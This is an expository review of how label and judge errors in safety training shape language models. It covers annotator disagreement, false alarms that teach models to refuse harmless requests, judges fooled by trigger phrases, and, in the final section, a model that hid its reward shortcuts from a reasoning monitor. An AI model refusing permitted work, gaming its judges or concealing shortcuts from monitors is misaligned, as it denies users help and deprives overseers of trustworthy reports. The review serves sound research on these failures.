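*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on average cost. Later methods, reviewed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), replace that limit with a high-probability guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. These methods improve how a system uses the costs, but they still depend on someone's labels of what is harmful.

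### How well the cost model and the annotators did

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on answers that it had not trained on.

| What the cost model had to predict | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Which of two answers is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

From the second round on, the cost model got about one safety label in seven wrong. The questions had probably become harder, because researchers had started adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The test also counts the crowdworkers' labels as correct, so a model that copied their mistakes would score higher than one that avoided them.

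The crowdworkers often disagreed, but asking them to judge safety and helpfulness separately reduced the error in the labels before training began. They agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when annotators gave one overall preference. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones.

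If every judgement had two possible answers, one of them right, and people made mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 66.53% would mean that each person was right about 79% of the time and a majority vote of five people would be right about 93% of the time. This calculation does not apply if people disagree because they have different views of what is harmful.

### Mistakes and sincere disagreement

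For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to study differences between raters. In one part of the project, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a "yes" to any question counted as an unsafe rating from that person. Safety experts also labelled the conversations.

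The experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Suppose the experts called half of the conversations unsafe, which is roughly the balance the researchers aimed for. Then the majority missed 60% of the unsafe conversations if the experts are right, while the experts wrongly flagged 39% of the safe ones if the majority is right. An error rate for safety labels therefore means little unless it is clear whose judgments are being treated as correct.

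Some of the gap may have little to do with danger. The experts write the rating guidelines, and the questions include whether the chatbot endorsed a brand or took a political side. An expert who knows the policy may see a violation in what an ordinary user considers a harmless opinion.

Agreement also varied between groups. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

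Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that they cannot yet tell sincere differences of belief from carelessness or a badly designed task in the remaining ratings.

Adding raters reduces random error in a label, but it doesn't resolve sincere disagreement about what is unsafe. Suppose 40% of people consider an answer unsafe. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, will label it unsafe about a third of the time, while a panel of 101 will almost always label it safe. The larger panel's label is more consistent, but it teaches the model that the answer is acceptable and doesn't record that 40% of people object.

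Other labeling errors would be obvious to almost anyone. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (2023) reproduces an example from training data in which annotators had rated a harmful answer as rarely or not harmful. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of safety classifiers for businesses, audited public safety datasets and found that many labels depended on keywords and ignored context. Labeling this way would mark a question about how to kill a frozen computer program as dangerous and a politely worded threat as safe. The project used a second model to propose new labels, and changed some from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe.

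A changed label does not always mean the old one was a mistake. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabelled two datasets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, with an automatic judge because its criteria for harm differed from theirs. Counting those changes as annotator errors would overstate the error rate.

The effect of correcting labels is easier to measure in mathematics, where answers have a definite standard. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, often over notation or formatting. Of these, 38.5% were correct. A model trained with such errors repaired scored 54.46, compared with 51.82 without the repair, so the wrong rejections lowered the score by less than three points despite being common.

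### How false alarms teach a model to refuse

In safety training, a false alarm can slow learning and also push the model to refuse a harmless question, because refusing is always possible and has a low cost. Suppose that, for the question about the frozen computer program, a helpful answer earns a reward of 3, while a refusal earns a reward of −1 and has a cost of −2. If the cost model correctly gives the helpful answer a cost of −1, training favors that answer until the multiplier λ reaches 4. If keyword labels have taught the cost model to give the helpful answer a cost of 1.5, training favors refusing once λ passes about 1.14.

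The same multiplier, λ, applies to every question. If the model keeps giving harmful answers on some other subject, λ rises and the model starts refusing the harmless question too.

Such a refusal can also become permanent. *Rate or Fate?* analyses training as a process that can only make existing behaviour more or less likely, so a kind of answer that starts with zero probability never appears. A model that always refuses a certain harmless question therefore never produces the answer that would let annotators see their mistake.

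*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and more difficult one. Developers have largely solved the older test, but models still refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Some of these refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the model's own training. Many services run such a classifier, which can stop a request before the model has finished replying. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the total. Correcting the model's safety labels would not remove those blocks, because the classifier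 has its own labels and threshold.

The label "refusal" can be wrong too. A common method looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer. Across all the prompts in the study, including harmful ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge that considered the answers gave it 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. The method undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% against the judge's 11.5%, because that model tended to refuse in a conversational tone.

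These measurements don't show which training labels caused the refusals. The most direct experiment on how false alarms teach avoidance used arithmetic problems. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with a checker that rejected every answer in English, even when the sum was right. At first, the checker rejected nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models later improved at arithmetic, but more slowly to start than usual.

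The models avoided whatever triggered the rejections and found another way to give a correct answer. With safety labels, a model may have no other way to answer. If the signal rejects every answer about a medicine, however it is phrased, the only response it accepts is a refusal. Egashira and colleagues make the related point that if a checker rejects everything in one domain, training there can at best plateau. Their experiments did not include refusals, so they are indirect evidence.

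### Automatic judges that accept bad answers

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train with automatic judges. Researchers have measured the judges' errors mostly in mathematics and code, where a miss is a wrong answer that the judge accepts and a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects.

Judges differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi report that on the MATH-500 test set, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another test, a model trained to score mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Youden's index J is about 0.50 for the language model judge and 0.59 for the scoring model, so if their errors were random, a model should be able to learn from either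 one's labels.

Many of the errors are systematic. In one study in the review, answers consisting of a single symbol or an empty opening phrase raised the average miss rate of three older models, to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When a model was trained against a judge that accepted such phrases, 94.26% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

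Combining several judges may help less than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

Egashira and colleagues, whose "python" and "Certainly" results appear in the discussion of clustered errors, varied misses and false alarms separately. They trained two small models on sums with decimals. The models got about 20% of the sums right at first and 90% after training with a perfect checker. The researchers then added one fault at a time to the checker.

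| Fault in the checker | Kind of error | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers at random | False alarm | Learns more slowly |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | False alarm | Learns more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers at random | Miss | Learns more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Miss | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Miss | Stops improving early |
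| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Miss | Collapses |

Most of the delayed models eventually scored about as well as a model with a perfect checker, but Gupta and Joshi note a lower final score for OLMo when the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random.

The difference between the last two rows comes from the behaviour that accompanies each word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and kept its reasoning mostly correct. With "python", it wrote something that looked like computer code and made up the output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

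C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A*(y) measures how much better or worse an answer is than the model's other answers to the same question, according to a perfect checker. If two of four answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If a trigger appears in both wrong answers and one correct one, its conditional advantage, which is the average over those three answers, is −1/3. Among common triggers, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

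A safety judge could have the same kind of fault, such as accepting any answer that contains a warning. If the model's warnings mostly appeared in careful answers, training would add warnings to every answer and then stop reducing harm. If they mostly appeared in dangerous instructions, training would reinforce the instructions along with the warnings. The judge's overall miss rate before training would not show which of these to expect.

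The checker that accepted answers close to the right number allowed errors both above and below it. In another test, the researchers allowed errors on only one side. This lowered the miss rate at the start, meaning the checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that one-sided errors push the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

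When a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at one training step in ten, models that would have reached a plateau mostly recovered. Preventing the collapse required a perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. This suggests that in safety training, people would need to review a sample of answers regularly, and far more of them if the judge consistently rewards harmful behaviour by mistake.

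In theory, the two kinds of random error also have different effects. In *Rate or Fate?*, false alarms determine how quickly the last bad answers disappear when J is positive. Doubling a long training run cuts the remaining share of bad answers to about a quarter if the checker never rejects a good answer, but only halves it if the checker sometimes does. Once nearly all answers are good, most rejections are false alarms, and the few correct rejections carry less weight.

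This prediction is about very long training, so it does not necessarily conflict with the code-writing experiment, which lasted a limited time and found that misses did slightly more harm than false alarms at the same J. The theory also assumes that the model cannot learn to trigger the errors, so it applies poorly to the judges that accepted "Thought Process:".

In training on code, the source of the errors matters. Plesner and colleagues report that random errors in 30% of groups of answers lowered performance by only about 2 percentage points. When they used language models as judges instead, training with a small judge reached a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a larger one. Missed errors can also be nearly harmless. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests for code inflated the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

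### Training on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another place to look for bad behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, which estimated the effect of putting training pressure directly on this reasoning. Google looked at a small training run that was not part of any production model and searched for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended.

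During training, mentions of shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

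Under the pressure, the model mentioned its shortcuts less often but apparently did not take fewer of them. A monitor that relied on these mentions would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end.
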